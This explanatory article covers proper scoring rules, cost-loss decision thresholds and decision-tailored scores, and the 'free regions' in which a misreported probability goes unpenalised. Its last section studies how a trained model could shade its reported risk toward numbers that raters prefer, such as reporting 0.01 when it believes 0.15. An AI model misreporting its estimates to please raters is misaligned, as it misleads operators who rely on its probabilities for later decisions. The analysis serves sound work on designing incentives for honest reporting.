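# Decision-tailored scoring rules and misreporting outside the decisions they score

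## Probability forecasts, scores and the decisions they serve

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as rain tomorrow, a disease in a patient, or a breakdown in a machine. A single outcome can rarely show that the number was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been right. People who evaluate forecasts therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that penalize each reported probability based on the outcome, and they add up the penalties over many forecasts. Much of the early work came from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the evaluation of weather forecasts as a subject of more than half a century's controversy.

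*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the two main uses of scores. A score can encourage a human assessor to be careful and honest. A statistician can also fit a model by searching for the parameters with the best average score, so the choice of score affects the fitted model as well as its evaluation.

People mostly want forecasts to help them make decisions, so one natural way to score a forecast is by the decision it leads to. The forecaster then scores well if the report led to the right action and badly if it did not. But many different reports can lead to the same action. If a score depends only on what the current decision needs, can a model report anything about the rest without penalty? And does that matter if someone later uses the report, or the model, for a different decision?

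### Proper and strictly proper scores

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, set the problem up as a game against Nature. The forecaster quotes a probability distribution Q for some uncertain quantity, Nature reveals the value x, and the forecaster pays a penalty S(x, Q). Before the outcome arrives, a forecaster whose actual beliefs are P can only work out the average penalty to expect from each possible quote, written S(P, Q). The score is proper if, whatever P happens to be, quoting P gives the lowest expected penalty, perhaps tied with other quotes. It is strictly proper if quoting P is the only way to get that lowest value. (Gneiting and Raftery give the same definitions with the sign flipped, as rewards. They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952.)

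For a yes/no event the whole distribution boils down to one number. Call the forecaster's belief p and the report q. The best-known strictly proper score for this case is the Brier score: the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is the added penalty for reporting something other than the belief. It is zero only when q = p, and it grows with the square of the gap between them. A forecaster who believes 0.15 and reports 0.01 expects a penalty of 0.1275 from the uncertainty plus a small further penalty of 0.0196 from the misreport.

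Many sensible-looking formulas fail this test. One is the absolute difference between report and outcome, an example from *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018). If the forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this penalty falls as q falls, so the best report is always zero. With a belief of 0.15, the expected penalty is 0.255 for the honest report and 0.15 for a report of zero.

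### Misreports, errors and calibration

A bad number can have two quite different causes. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness in weather forecasts: consistency, meaning that the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment; quality, meaning that it matches what then happens; and value, the benefit that users get from acting on it. A misreport is a failure of consistency: the report differs from what the forecaster believes. An error is a belief that differs from the truth, and it damages quality even when the forecaster is perfectly honest. (For a model, "belief" is shorthand for the probability that its own internal processing supports, whatever number it ends up printing.)

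Suppose a machine fails on 15% of nights like tonight. One model estimates the chance of failure at 0.01 and reports 0.01. Another estimates it at 0.15 but also reports 0.01. The first report is an error and the second is a misreport, but the person reading the screen sees the same number. The Brier score cannot distinguish them either, since both models average a penalty of 0.1471 over many such nights. A strictly proper score does remove the second model's incentive to misreport, because by that model's own estimate, reporting 0.15 would have a lower expected penalty.

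Honesty is also different from calibration, though people often confuse them. Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as statistical consistency between the forecasts and the observations. Roughly, the event should happen on about 10% of the occasions when the forecaster reports 10%. This doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes, so an honest forecaster with poor beliefs will be badly calibrated, and a dishonest one can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a machine has a 1% risk of failure on half of all nights and a 15% risk on the other half, and a model's estimates are correct for both. If the model reports 8% every night, it is perfectly calibrated, because the machine fails on 8% of nights. But it misreports its estimate every night, and its reports don't distinguish the safer nights from the riskier ones.

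### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss model to connect a probability to an action. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model back to work by Ångström in 1922. A user who protects against an adverse event pays a cost C whether or not the event occurs. A user who doesn't protect loses L if the event occurs and pays nothing otherwise. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, still uses this set-up, with the usual condition that C is more than zero and less than L. Outside those limits nobody needs a forecast, because protection is either free or costs at least as much as the loss.

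A small example makes this concrete. Each evening a model reports the probability that a machine will fail overnight if nobody touches it. A failure costs 100. An inspection costs 20 and prevents the failure. The operator's expenses are:

| | Machine would fail | Machine would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | C = 20 | C = 20 |
| Do not inspect | L = 100 | 0 |

Richardson derives the decision rule by considering only the occasions when the probability has a particular value p. Inspecting on all of them costs the operator C each time. Never inspecting costs pL on average, because a fraction p of the occasions bring the loss L and the rest cost nothing. Inspection is therefore cheaper when C < pL, that is, when p > C/L. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits this criterion to Thompson and Brier in 1955 and leaves the user free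 to do either when p = C/L, where the two courses cost the same. A convention is needed to break the tie, and the simplest is to act when p is at least C/L.

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the probability at which the user switches from not acting to acting. For the machine it is 20/100 = 0.2. At a probability of 0.15, waiting costs 15 on average and inspection costs 20, so the operator should wait. At 0.01, waiting costs only 1, so the case for waiting is much stronger. At 0.35, waiting costs 35, so the operator should inspect.

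The operator also prefers to see low numbers, and would rather get a report of 0.01 than one of 0.15, even though both lead to leaving the machine alone tonight. The table of expenses does not include this preference.

Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson collects ratios from the few studies that have applied the model to actual businesses: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads. Stephenson takes 0.1 as typical for users of weather warnings. The machine's threshold of 0.2 is therefore fairly high but not implausible.

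Forecasters issue probabilities mainly because users' thresholds vary this much. A yes/no forecast already has a threshold built in. Carter notes that if the forecaster names the more likely outcome, that threshold is 0.5 for everyone, which suits hardly any of the users on Richardson's list. Richardson shows the effect for five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts from a single yes/no forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When each user could apply their own threshold to a probability, every user did better and a much wider range of them benefited. Wilks, a meteorologist at Cornell, says the probabilistic format is essential for keeping the forecaster's role separate from the decision maker's. The forecaster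 supplies p, the user supplies C and L, and neither needs to understand the other's work.

That division of labour works only if the reported number is the forecaster's p. Richardson's rule assumes reliable probabilities that users can take at face value.

The model also assumes that the user can put a figure on every consequence and cares only about the long-run average. Stephenson considers a user who worries instead about an occasional disastrous month. In a simulated month of 30 daily forecasts, with a one-in-thirty daily chance of a damaging event and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the expected loss was lowest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of the quiet days, but the risk of very large total losses was lowest at 23%. A cautious user should therefore act at a lower probability than C/L. For the machine, a cautious operator would still have a threshold, but it would be somewhat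 below 0.2. The more recent *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* loosens the assumptions further. It compares ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven systems with penalties for losses that compound and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms.

### Turning the decision into a score

Suppose the operator wants to score the model and cares only about the inspection decision. The obvious method is to act on each report as if it were honest, then score the model by the operator's resulting loss. Dawid and Musio show that this always produces a proper score, and that it works for virtually any decision problem, with any set of actions and an essentially arbitrary loss function.

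Write a_Q for the action that has the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are Q. The new score is S(x, Q) = L(x, a_Q), the loss from taking that action when the outcome turns out to be x. Take a forecaster who believes P. By reporting P, the forecaster gets the operator to choose a_P, which is the best available action according to P. By reporting some other Q, the forecaster gets the operator to choose a_Q, and according to P that action can tie with a_P at best. In symbols,

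S(P, Q) = L(P, a_Q) ≥ L(P, a_P) = S(P, P).

So no misreport can lower the expected penalty. The proof requires only that a best action exists. Brehmer and Gneiting give examples with infinitely many possible actions where there is no best action, because some further adjustment always improves the result, but with two actions there always is one.

The "≥" is where the trouble lies. It becomes an equality whenever P and Q recommend the same action. For the machine, the construction gives the following penalties, with the last two columns showing the average that a model expects to pay under two different beliefs:

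| Report | Operator's action | Penalty if the machine would fail | Penalty if it would not | Expected penalty, belief 0.15 | Expected penalty, belief 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Wait | 100 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.2 or more | Inspect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model with a belief of 0.15 has an expected penalty of 15 whether it reports 0.15, 0.01, 0.19 or zero. Only a report of 0.2 or more raises the penalty, because it leads the operator to do an inspection that the model's belief does not justify. The increase is 5, which is also the operator's regret, meaning the added expected cost of acting on the report instead of on the model's belief. A model with a belief of 0.01 can likewise report 0.15 without raising its expected penalty, but a report of 0.2 or more would raise it by 19.

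The score is proper because no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. It is not strictly proper, since other reports can have the same expected penalty. The free region is the set of all reports that share the honest report's expected penalty. For beliefs of both 0.15 and 0.01, it is everything below 0.2. For a belief of 0.35, it runs from 0.2 to 1. For a belief of exactly 0.2, it covers every possible report, because waiting and inspecting both have an expected cost of 20.

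Setting the threshold at one half and scoring a wrong call 1 and a right call 0 gives misclassification error, which Brehmer and Gneiting call the most popular performance measure in binary classification. They derive it by using the same construction to repair the absolute-difference score from earlier. They point out that it is proper, though not strictly proper, contrary to bloggers who had called it improper, and they accept that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance. A classifier under that score has a free region on each side of 0.5, just as the machine model has one on each side of 0.2. Both scores are decision-tailored, meaning that they are proper scores that put most or all of their weight on the thresholds of particular decisions. The Brier score puts some weight on every threshold.

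Inside a free region, penalties are equal for each outcome, not just in expectation: a report of 0.15 is penalized exactly as much as a report of 0.01, whether or not the machine fails. If two models have identical beliefs, but one reports them faithfully and the other reports 0.01 whenever its belief is below 0.2, their total inspection scores will match exactly after any number of nights. They can never be told apart by that score. Under the Brier score, the second model's penalty would be higher by an average of 0.0196 on nights when its belief was 0.15.

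An operator who kept a log could still notice that the 0.01 reports were too low on average. If half the nights behind those reports carried a 1% risk and half a 15% risk, the machine would fail on about 8% of them. Richardson notes that users can generally correct forecasts of this kind by relabelling the probabilities, which here would mean reading each 0.01 as 0.08. Relabelling corrects the average but cannot recover which nights carried the 15% risk, because the model reported 0.01 for both kinds of night. This doesn't affect the inspection decision, since the operator would leave the machine alone until morning at 0.01, 0.08 or 0.15.

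## How a score divides its penalties among decisions

The inspection score is an operator's bill, and the Brier score, though defined as a squared difference, is a kind of bill too. It is the total loss of a set of imagined operators, one for every possible threshold between 0 and 1, who all act on the same report and count equally. If only the operator with a threshold of 0.2 counts, the total is the inspection score. Practically every proper score for a yes/no event has this structure, and the scores differ only in how much each operator counts.

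Schervish published this result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to Shuford and coauthors in 1966. It credits Schervish with recognizing that the sum runs over decisions with different cost-loss ratios.

### Schervish's representation

For a single user with threshold t, we can measure money in units of the user's loss, so that L = 1 and protection costs t. If the event happens, the user pays at least t, because even someone with perfect foresight would have bought protection. Excluding that unavoidable cost, a user who fails to protect loses an extra 1 − t if the event happens, and a user who protects wastes t if it doesn't. For the machine, where a failure costs 100, the extra loss is 80 for a missed failure and 20 for a needless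 inspection.

Now give the same report q to users with every possible threshold. Users with thresholds up to q protect, and users with thresholds above q do not. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q loses 1 − t. If it doesn't, everyone with a threshold up to q loses t. The threshold weight, w(t), is how much the score counts a user whose threshold is t. The penalty for reporting q is then

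∫_q^1 (1 − t) w(t) dt if the event happens, and

∫_0^q t w(t) dt if it does not.

Any weight that is never negative gives a proper score. Conversely, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives mild conditions under which a proper score has such a weight. The score must not be infinite everywhere, and it must not jump at reports of 0 or 1. The weight can include spikes, which put a finite amount of weight on a single point. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), one spike represents one yes/no decision, a sum of spikes represents a mixture of decisions, and a smooth weight represents a continuous range of them.

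A score's weights can also be found by plotting an honest forecaster's expected penalty against the forecaster's belief, p. The weight at threshold t is minus the curve's second derivative there, which measures how sharply the curve bends downward. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which has a second derivative of −2 everywhere, so the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the inspection score, the expected penalty is 100p below 0.2 and a flat 20 above it. The graph is two straight lines that meet at 0.2, where the slope drops from 100 to 0, so the score has a spike of weight 100 there and no weight anywhere else.

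### The cost of a misreport

If a forecaster believes p but reports a lower number, q, the misreport changes the action only for users with thresholds above q and up to p. Users with lower thresholds protect either way, and users with higher thresholds stay unprotected either way.

Consider one of them, with threshold t. Acting on the honest report, this user protects, and expects to waste (1 − p)t. Acting on the misreport, the user does nothing, and expects to lose p(1 − t). The difference is

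p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

If the report is higher than the belief, the same steps give t − p. Adding up over all the affected users gives the expected cost of reporting q when believing p:

∫ |t − p| w(t) dt, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

Each user's term is the regret from section one multiplied by a weight. It is small when the user's threshold is close to the belief, because the user is then nearly indifferent. A small misreport therefore adds little penalty, since it affects few users and causes each of them little regret. For a smooth weight, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* approximates the penalty as ½ w(p)(q − p)², so halving a small misreport cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

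A misreport incurs no penalty exactly when there is no weight between the belief and the report, so the free region extends from the belief in both directions until it meets some weight. A spike located exactly at the belief adds no penalty, since |t − p| is zero there, and the free region continues on both sides of it. For a score to be strictly proper, every interval between 0 and 1, however short, must contain some weight.

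A score built from k separate thresholds can't meet that condition. The thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into k + 1 intervals, and all reports within an interval get the same score. Suppose the machine's score also counts a second decision about the same failure, with a cost of 5 and a loss of 100. The second decision's threshold is 0.05, so the intervals are now below 0.05, from 0.05 up to 0.2, and from 0.2 upward. A model with a belief of 0.15 can no longer report 0.01 without raising its expected penalty, because that report would lead the second user to skip protection, at an expected cost of 15 instead of 5. But the model can still report 0.06 or 0.19 without raising its expected penalty.

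Adding thresholds shortens the pieces. With a threshold at every whole percentage point, a forecaster could shade a report by less than one point without penalty, which would rarely matter. But real thresholds are not spread so evenly. The business users on Richardson's list all had ratios between 0.01 and 0.125. A score built from all of them would not penalize misreporting within the range from 0.125 to 1, so a forecaster who was 95% sure of ice on the roads could safely report 13%.

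### Four weights compared

The table shows the penalties for two misreports by a model with a belief of 0.15. The first row is in the operator's money and the other rows are in arbitrary units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | Weight w(t) | Free region for belief 0.15 | Extra cost of reporting 0.01 | Extra cost of reporting 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Spike of 100 at 0.2 | 0 up to 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
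| Band | 10 from 0.15 to 0.25, otherwise zero | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier | 2 everywhere | 0.15 only | 0.0196 | 0.0225 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 0.15 only | 0.277 | 0.061 |

(Merkle and Steyvers, whose work comes up below, give the Brier score a weight of 1. That produces half the usual score and the same rankings.)

The band score is a compromise for an operator who knows the threshold only roughly. Inside the band, it rewards honest reports, so a model with a belief of 0.18 minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting 0.18. Outside the band, like the inspection score, it doesn't penalize misreports that stay on the same side. A model with a belief of 0.15, the band's lower edge, can therefore report any lower number without raising its expected penalty.

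The log score gives a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The two misreports in the table are about equally far from the belief, but the log score penalizes the lower one more than four times as much because its weight is about 101 at a threshold of 0.01 and under 5 at 0.30. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares formulas for combining several forecasts into one, confirms the link between this weight and the log score numerically. In one simulated world, a simple average of the forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster by 0.0891 bits per round, whether measured by the log score or by the weighted sum of users' avoidable costs.

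The log score puts so much weight near 0 and 1 that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and no later success can bring the average back down. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than those of Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite average log score. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

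Many evaluations use accuracy, which puts all its weight on a single point, 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers, with a share of more than half. Brier scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log scores in fewer than 5%. The problem is somewhat reduced because developers usually train classifiers on the log score or squared error and use accuracy only to compare the finished models.

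### Tailored scores

In *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011) consider a decision maker who consults an expert. They build the expert's score from the decision maker's problem and utility function, so that the expert does well when the decision maker does. When the score has no neat formula, they compute it numerically and suggest showing it to the expert as a table or graph.

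A score tailored to a choice between two actions leaves a free region, as the inspection score does, but other tailored scores don't have to. It depends on how finely the action responds to the report. The machine's operator can only inspect or wait, so some misreports don't change the action and go unpenalized. By contrast, suppose a gambler can bet any share of their wealth for or against an event at even odds, and their utility is the logarithm of wealth. If the reported probability is q, where q is above one half, the best stake is a share 2q − 1 of the gambler's wealth. The gambler ends up with 2q times the starting wealth if the event happens and 2(1 − q) times if it doesn't. The logarithms of those two amounts are, apart from sign and a constant, the log score. Every change in the reported probability changes the stake, so every misreport lowers the gambler's expected utility, and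 the expert's score is strictly proper even though it comes from a single decision.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, see a practical obstacle in Johnstone and colleagues' approach: the decision maker has to state a utility for every combination of action and outcome. That is hard in complicated problems, and harder still when several people use the same forecast. Merkle and Steyvers instead use a family of weights due to Buja and coauthors,

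w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1),

in which the evaluator sets two numbers. The ratio α/(α + β) determines roughly where the weight is centred and plays the part of the cost-loss ratio. The sum α + β determines how tightly the weight gathers around that point, so a larger sum suits an evaluator who is surer of the threshold. Setting both numbers to 1 gives a constant weight, and setting both to 0 gives the log score.

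Merkle and Steyvers applied these scores to forecasts of world events and found that the choice of score greatly affected how forecasters compared. Among ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions, the Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, and the person in third place under the Brier score came last under the log score. Ten people is a small sample, but a second comparison used 624. The average forecast beat 519 of them under the Brier score, a typical "wisdom of crowds" result, but only 333, just over half, under a score that weights low thresholds heavily (α = 0.4, β = 3.45). All of these scores are strictly proper, so knowing that a score is strictly proper is little help in predicting which forecaster will come out ahead.

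Merkle and Steyvers also show that a strictly proper rule can give a forecaster almost the same score for very different reports, and they call such a rule "practically non-strict". With α = 30 and β = 90, the weight is centred on 0.25 and is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the rule is strictly proper. But the weight at a threshold of 0.5 is about a ten-millionth of the weight at 0.25, so someone who always reports 0.5 gets almost exactly the same score as someone who always reports 0.85.

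### Zero weight and a little weight

Some tailored scores put no weight on part of the range of thresholds. Assel and coauthors complained in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would find plausible. In response, Flores and colleagues proposed restricting the Brier and log scores to a band of relevant thresholds, which for a biopsy decision might run from 5% to 20%. This answers the complaint, but for a given outcome, all reports above the band now get the same score, as do all reports below it. A model that estimates a patient's risk at 60% could therefore report 21% or 100% without changing its score.

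Other designs put some weight on every interval, so every misreport carries some expected penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the same family of weights for language-model agents that report, at each step of a task, the probability that the task will succeed. One of the paper's choices, α = 2 and β = 4, gives a weight that peaks at 0.25 and falls to zero only at 0 and 1, though at 0.9 it is less than 1% of the peak.

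A simpler method is to add two scores together, which adds their weights. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies this for classifiers with several classes, adding a fixed penalty to the Brier or log score when the wrong class gets the highest probability. The penalty guarantees that every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one, which the Brier score alone does not. With three classes, a correct forecast can get a Brier penalty of 0.653 while an incorrect one gets 0.520. Ahmadian proves that the combined score is strictly proper as long as ties follow a consistent rule, and that an earlier proposal used a penalty four times larger than needed for three classes. It is unclear whether the combined score helps in picking better models, since the improvements in Ahmadian's ten-class experiments were not distinguishable from noise.

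The operator could do the same by charging the model its inspection penalty plus its Brier score, with one Brier point worth one unit of money. For a belief of 0.15, reporting 0.30 would raise the expected penalty by about 5.02, and reporting 0.01 would raise it by about 0.02. This score is strictly proper, but the incentive against the low report is about 250 times weaker than against the high one.

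A misreport can be detectable even when the incentive against it is weak. Suppose two models have the same beliefs, but one reports honestly and the other reports 0.01 when it believes 0.15. Their inspection penalties are the same, so their scores differ only in the Brier part. After about 100 nights with a belief of 0.15, the average gap would be twice its standard error. Shrinking the Brier part would not change this, because the gap and the noise would shrink in proportion. But two real models would also differ in their beliefs, so their inspection penalties would no longer cancel, and random swings of 20 or 80 would hide an average gap of 0.02.

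### More than two outcomes

When there are several possible outcomes, a belief is a list of probabilities, and thresholds become boundaries between regions. Each action's region contains all the beliefs for which that action is best. If the score is the user's loss, every report within a region gets the same penalty.

Suppose the machine can have a bearing fault, an electrical fault or no fault. Either fault costs 100 if nobody fixes it. The operator can wait, pay 20 for a mechanic to fix a bearing fault, or pay 20 for an electrician to fix an electrical fault, but can't send both. Waiting is best whenever each fault has a probability below 20%. A model whose actual estimates are 15% for a bearing fault and 2% for an electrical fault could therefore swap the two numbers, report zero for both or report 19% for both without penalty. The total chance of a fault in these reports ranges from 0%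 to 38%, whereas in the two-outcome version of the problem, every report in the free region keeps it below 20%.

The mechanic's region is larger still, containing every belief in which a bearing fault is at least 20% likely and more likely than an electrical fault. A model that assigns 30% to a bearing fault and 25% to an electrical fault could report that a bearing fault is certain.

Some decisions have no fixed probability threshold. An operator with fifty machines and three technicians will inspect the three machines with the highest reported probabilities, however high or low those are. Halving every probability would not change which machines are inspected. Schervish's representation does not cover this case, because each of its users decides about one event at a time. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) examines seven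 common metrics, including the Brier and log scores, and proves that none of them always ranks models by their value for this kind of selection.

### Does practical value ever justify zero weight?

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses Schervish's result to answer the philosophical question of why anyone should measure the accuracy of a belief with one proper score and not another. Levinstein argues that accuracy is practical value averaged over decisions that a person has yet to face. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive to work or accept a bet, and doesn't know which. The weight on each threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes the person would expect in it. With these weights, the person's average loss is a proper score.

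The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a random price between $0 and $2. All thresholds are then equally likely and the stakes are always the same. Someone who expects different decisions would weight the thresholds differently. Levinstein suggests something close to the log score for the chance that a house burns down, since probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 call for very different spending on insurance.

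On this account, the weight is zero over an interval only if the person is certain never to face a decision with a threshold there. An operator who was certain that tonight's inspection, with its threshold of 0.2, was the only decision at stake would need only the word "inspect" or "wait". A probability is useful because the threshold might change or someone else might need the forecast. If the price of an inspection fell to 10, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and an operator who waited because the model reported 0.01 when its actual probability was 0.15 would have an expected loss of 5 compared with inspecting.

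The biopsy band fails the same test. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment without waiting for the biopsy could well have a threshold above 50%, even if it may be implausible that a doctor would require that much risk before ordering a biopsy. Most criticisms of the standard scores are about how they distribute weight across thresholds. Schneider and colleagues treat each score's weight as a prior belief about future decisions, and they call the usual ones "pathological": the log score puts unlimited weight on extreme thresholds, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Assel and coauthors' criticism also has merit, because weight on irrelevant thresholds can put the wrong model first. These are good reasons to give some thresholds little weight, but they don't show that any threshold should have zero weight.

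Levinstein's argument does allow the weight to be very small. Levinstein accepts that probabilities of one in a million and one in ten million are practically equivalent for the house fire, and doubts that any decision about rain would depend on a threshold of 0.05. Similarly, if there is a 1% chance that the price of the operator's inspection falls to 10, the weight at 0.1 should be 1% of the full 100, and reporting 0.01 instead of 0.15 would add an expected penalty of 0.05. That penalty matches the operator's expected loss from the misreport, but it may be far too small to keep a forecaster honest.

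Levinstein also assumes, for simplicity, that people value beliefs only for the decisions they lead to. The operator who would rather see 0.01 than 0.15 on the screen does not fit that assumption.

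## Why a model would misreport where the score is indifferent

In a free region, a model that believes 0.15 can report 0.01 without penalty, but the score gives it no reason to, so it might as well report 0.15.

The model has to report some number, and inside a free region the inspection score does not determine which one. This makes "might as well" the weak point in the objection. Something else must determine the number, and the report will be honest only if that factor favours honesty. The most likely factors are habits from earlier training, saved effort, and side rewards, meaning anything besides the score that rewards some reports more than others.

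Habits can work in the objection's favour. Suppose developers first train a model on the log score, so that it learns to report roughly what it believes, and then train it further on the inspection score alone. For a belief of 0.15, the second round doesn't push the report anywhere as long as it stays below 0.2, so the honest habit may well survive. But a dishonest habit would survive for the same reason. If the model had already learned to give reassuring numbers, the inspection score would not correct it. (Whether such habits also carry over to new decisions is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

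A less sinister reason is to save effort. A quick look at the sensors might show that tonight's risk is well below 0.2, while only a slow analysis would show whether it is 0.01 or 0.15. The slow analysis can't change the inspection decision, so it can't improve the inspection score, and a model that skips it could report 0.08 on every such night. Under the Brier score, if the two risks are equally common, the analysis would lower the average penalty by 0.0049, which may or may not be worth the computation. Reporting 0.08 is a misreport if the model has the finer estimate, but not if it skipped the analysis, because 0.08 is then what it believes.

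Side rewards are the most worrying possible cause, because they can push reports toward the numbers people prefer. The machine's operator would rather see 0.01 than 0.15. If the operator also rates each evening's report, and the developers use those ratings in training, low numbers earn slightly more reward than high ones.

### An expert with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a closely related problem, in which an expert is scored on the forecast and also cares what the decision maker does with it. In the paper's example, a small-town mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast chance of rain is low enough, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

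Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors at a forecast of 0.4 or more, the forecaster's pay depends on the Brier score, and the kickback is worth 0.01 Brier points. A forecaster who believes 0.35 can report 0.4, which worsens the expected score by 0.05² = 0.0025, and collect the 0.01. The forecaster gains by misreporting any belief between 0.3 and 0.4. Below 0.3, the expected loss in score exceeds the kickback. The Brier score is strictly proper, but that guarantees honesty only when the score is all the forecaster cares about.

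Boutilier's remedy is for the mayor to pay an ordinary proper score minus whatever the chosen decision is worth to the forecaster, so the deduction cancels the kickback. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a stake in the decision has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, only that the mayor will make the right deduction afterwards. If the mayor kept the threshold secret but made no deduction, the incentive to misreport would be weaker but would not disappear.

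The mayor may not know exactly how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor knows each stake to within a range of width δ, a misreport can gain the forecaster at most 2δ. For a yes/no event, if the score's threshold weight is at least m everywhere, the report stays within √(4δ/m) of the belief, so a larger weight keeps the report closer. With the Brier weight of 2 and δ = 0.005, that distance is at most 0.1.

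Boutilier then in effect argues for decision-tailored scores. A misreport harms the mayor only if it changes the decision, so the score needs strong penalties only near the decision's threshold. When the expert's interests already match the decision maker's, no deduction is needed, and the expert would consider only misreports that cannot change the decision. A model that pays the operator's inspection bill is in the same position as this expert.

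This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but it is little help in predicting which number the expert will choose inside a free region, because the expert's stake depends only on the decision. The kickback is the same whether the forecaster reports 0.4 or 0.9. The operator who prefers low numbers, by contrast, has a stake that varies with the report even when the decision stays the same.

### How far a side reward moves a report

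The side reward from reporting q is b(q), and its slope is b′(q). The forecaster now chooses the report q that minimizes the expected penalty minus b(q).

Consider a tiny increase in the report, starting from q. By the misreport-cost integral in the previous section, the only users whose actions change are those with thresholds right at q. Each has a regret of |q − p|, and the score counts them with weight w(q). The expected penalty therefore changes at a rate of (q − p)w(q), while the side reward changes at a rate of b′(q). At the best report the two rates are equal:

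(q − p) w(q) = b′(q).

If the slope and the weight change little between the belief and the report, both can be evaluated at the belief, which gives

q ≈ p + b′(p)/w(p).

The model shifts its report in the direction that raises the side reward. The shift is larger when the side reward is steep and smaller when the score puts a lot of weight near the belief.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a more general version, which also covers reports made up of several numbers. The shift is the slope of the side reward divided by the curvature of the score, which for a yes/no event is the weight w. They credit Boutilier and research on decision markets with showing that honest reporting is no longer optimal under a fixed proper score when a side reward varies with the report. Their formula is an approximation for small side rewards, and it requires a positive weight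 at the belief. If the weight there is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the report moves until it reaches either a region with positive weight or the end of the scale.

For the machine, suppose the side reward falls linearly by 0.01 as the report rises from 0 to 1. Lowering the report from 0.15 to 0 then gains only 0.0015. The table shows how the best report for two beliefs depends on the weight the score puts on thresholds below 0.2.

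| Weight below 0.2 | Best report, belief 0.15 | Best report, belief 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Brier) | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 (Brier, counted at a hundredth) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (inspection score) | 0 | 0 |

Under the full Brier score, the shift is −0.01/2 = −0.005, which hardly matters. A reader who knew about it could add 0.005 to each report and recover the honest number, except for beliefs below 0.005, which are all reported as zero. With a weight of 0.02, the shift would be −0.5. That would take the reports for nights with a 15% risk and nights with a 1% risk below zero, so both are reported as zero and no correction can separate them. This happens even though the score is still strictly proper.

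With zero weight, the size of the side reward doesn't matter. Slopes of 0.01 and 0.000001 both send the report to zero, because no penalty opposes them. If the operator finds a flat zero suspicious and likes 0.01 best, the report goes to 0.01 instead. A tiny side reward for honesty, such as an occasional audit of the model's reasoning, would work the same way, which is why adding a little weight everywhere is an obvious remedy to try. A free region therefore leaves the outcome to whichever small incentive is present. The objection at the start of this section is right that this doesn't in itself favour dishonesty, but the people who read a forecast often have a preference about what it says.

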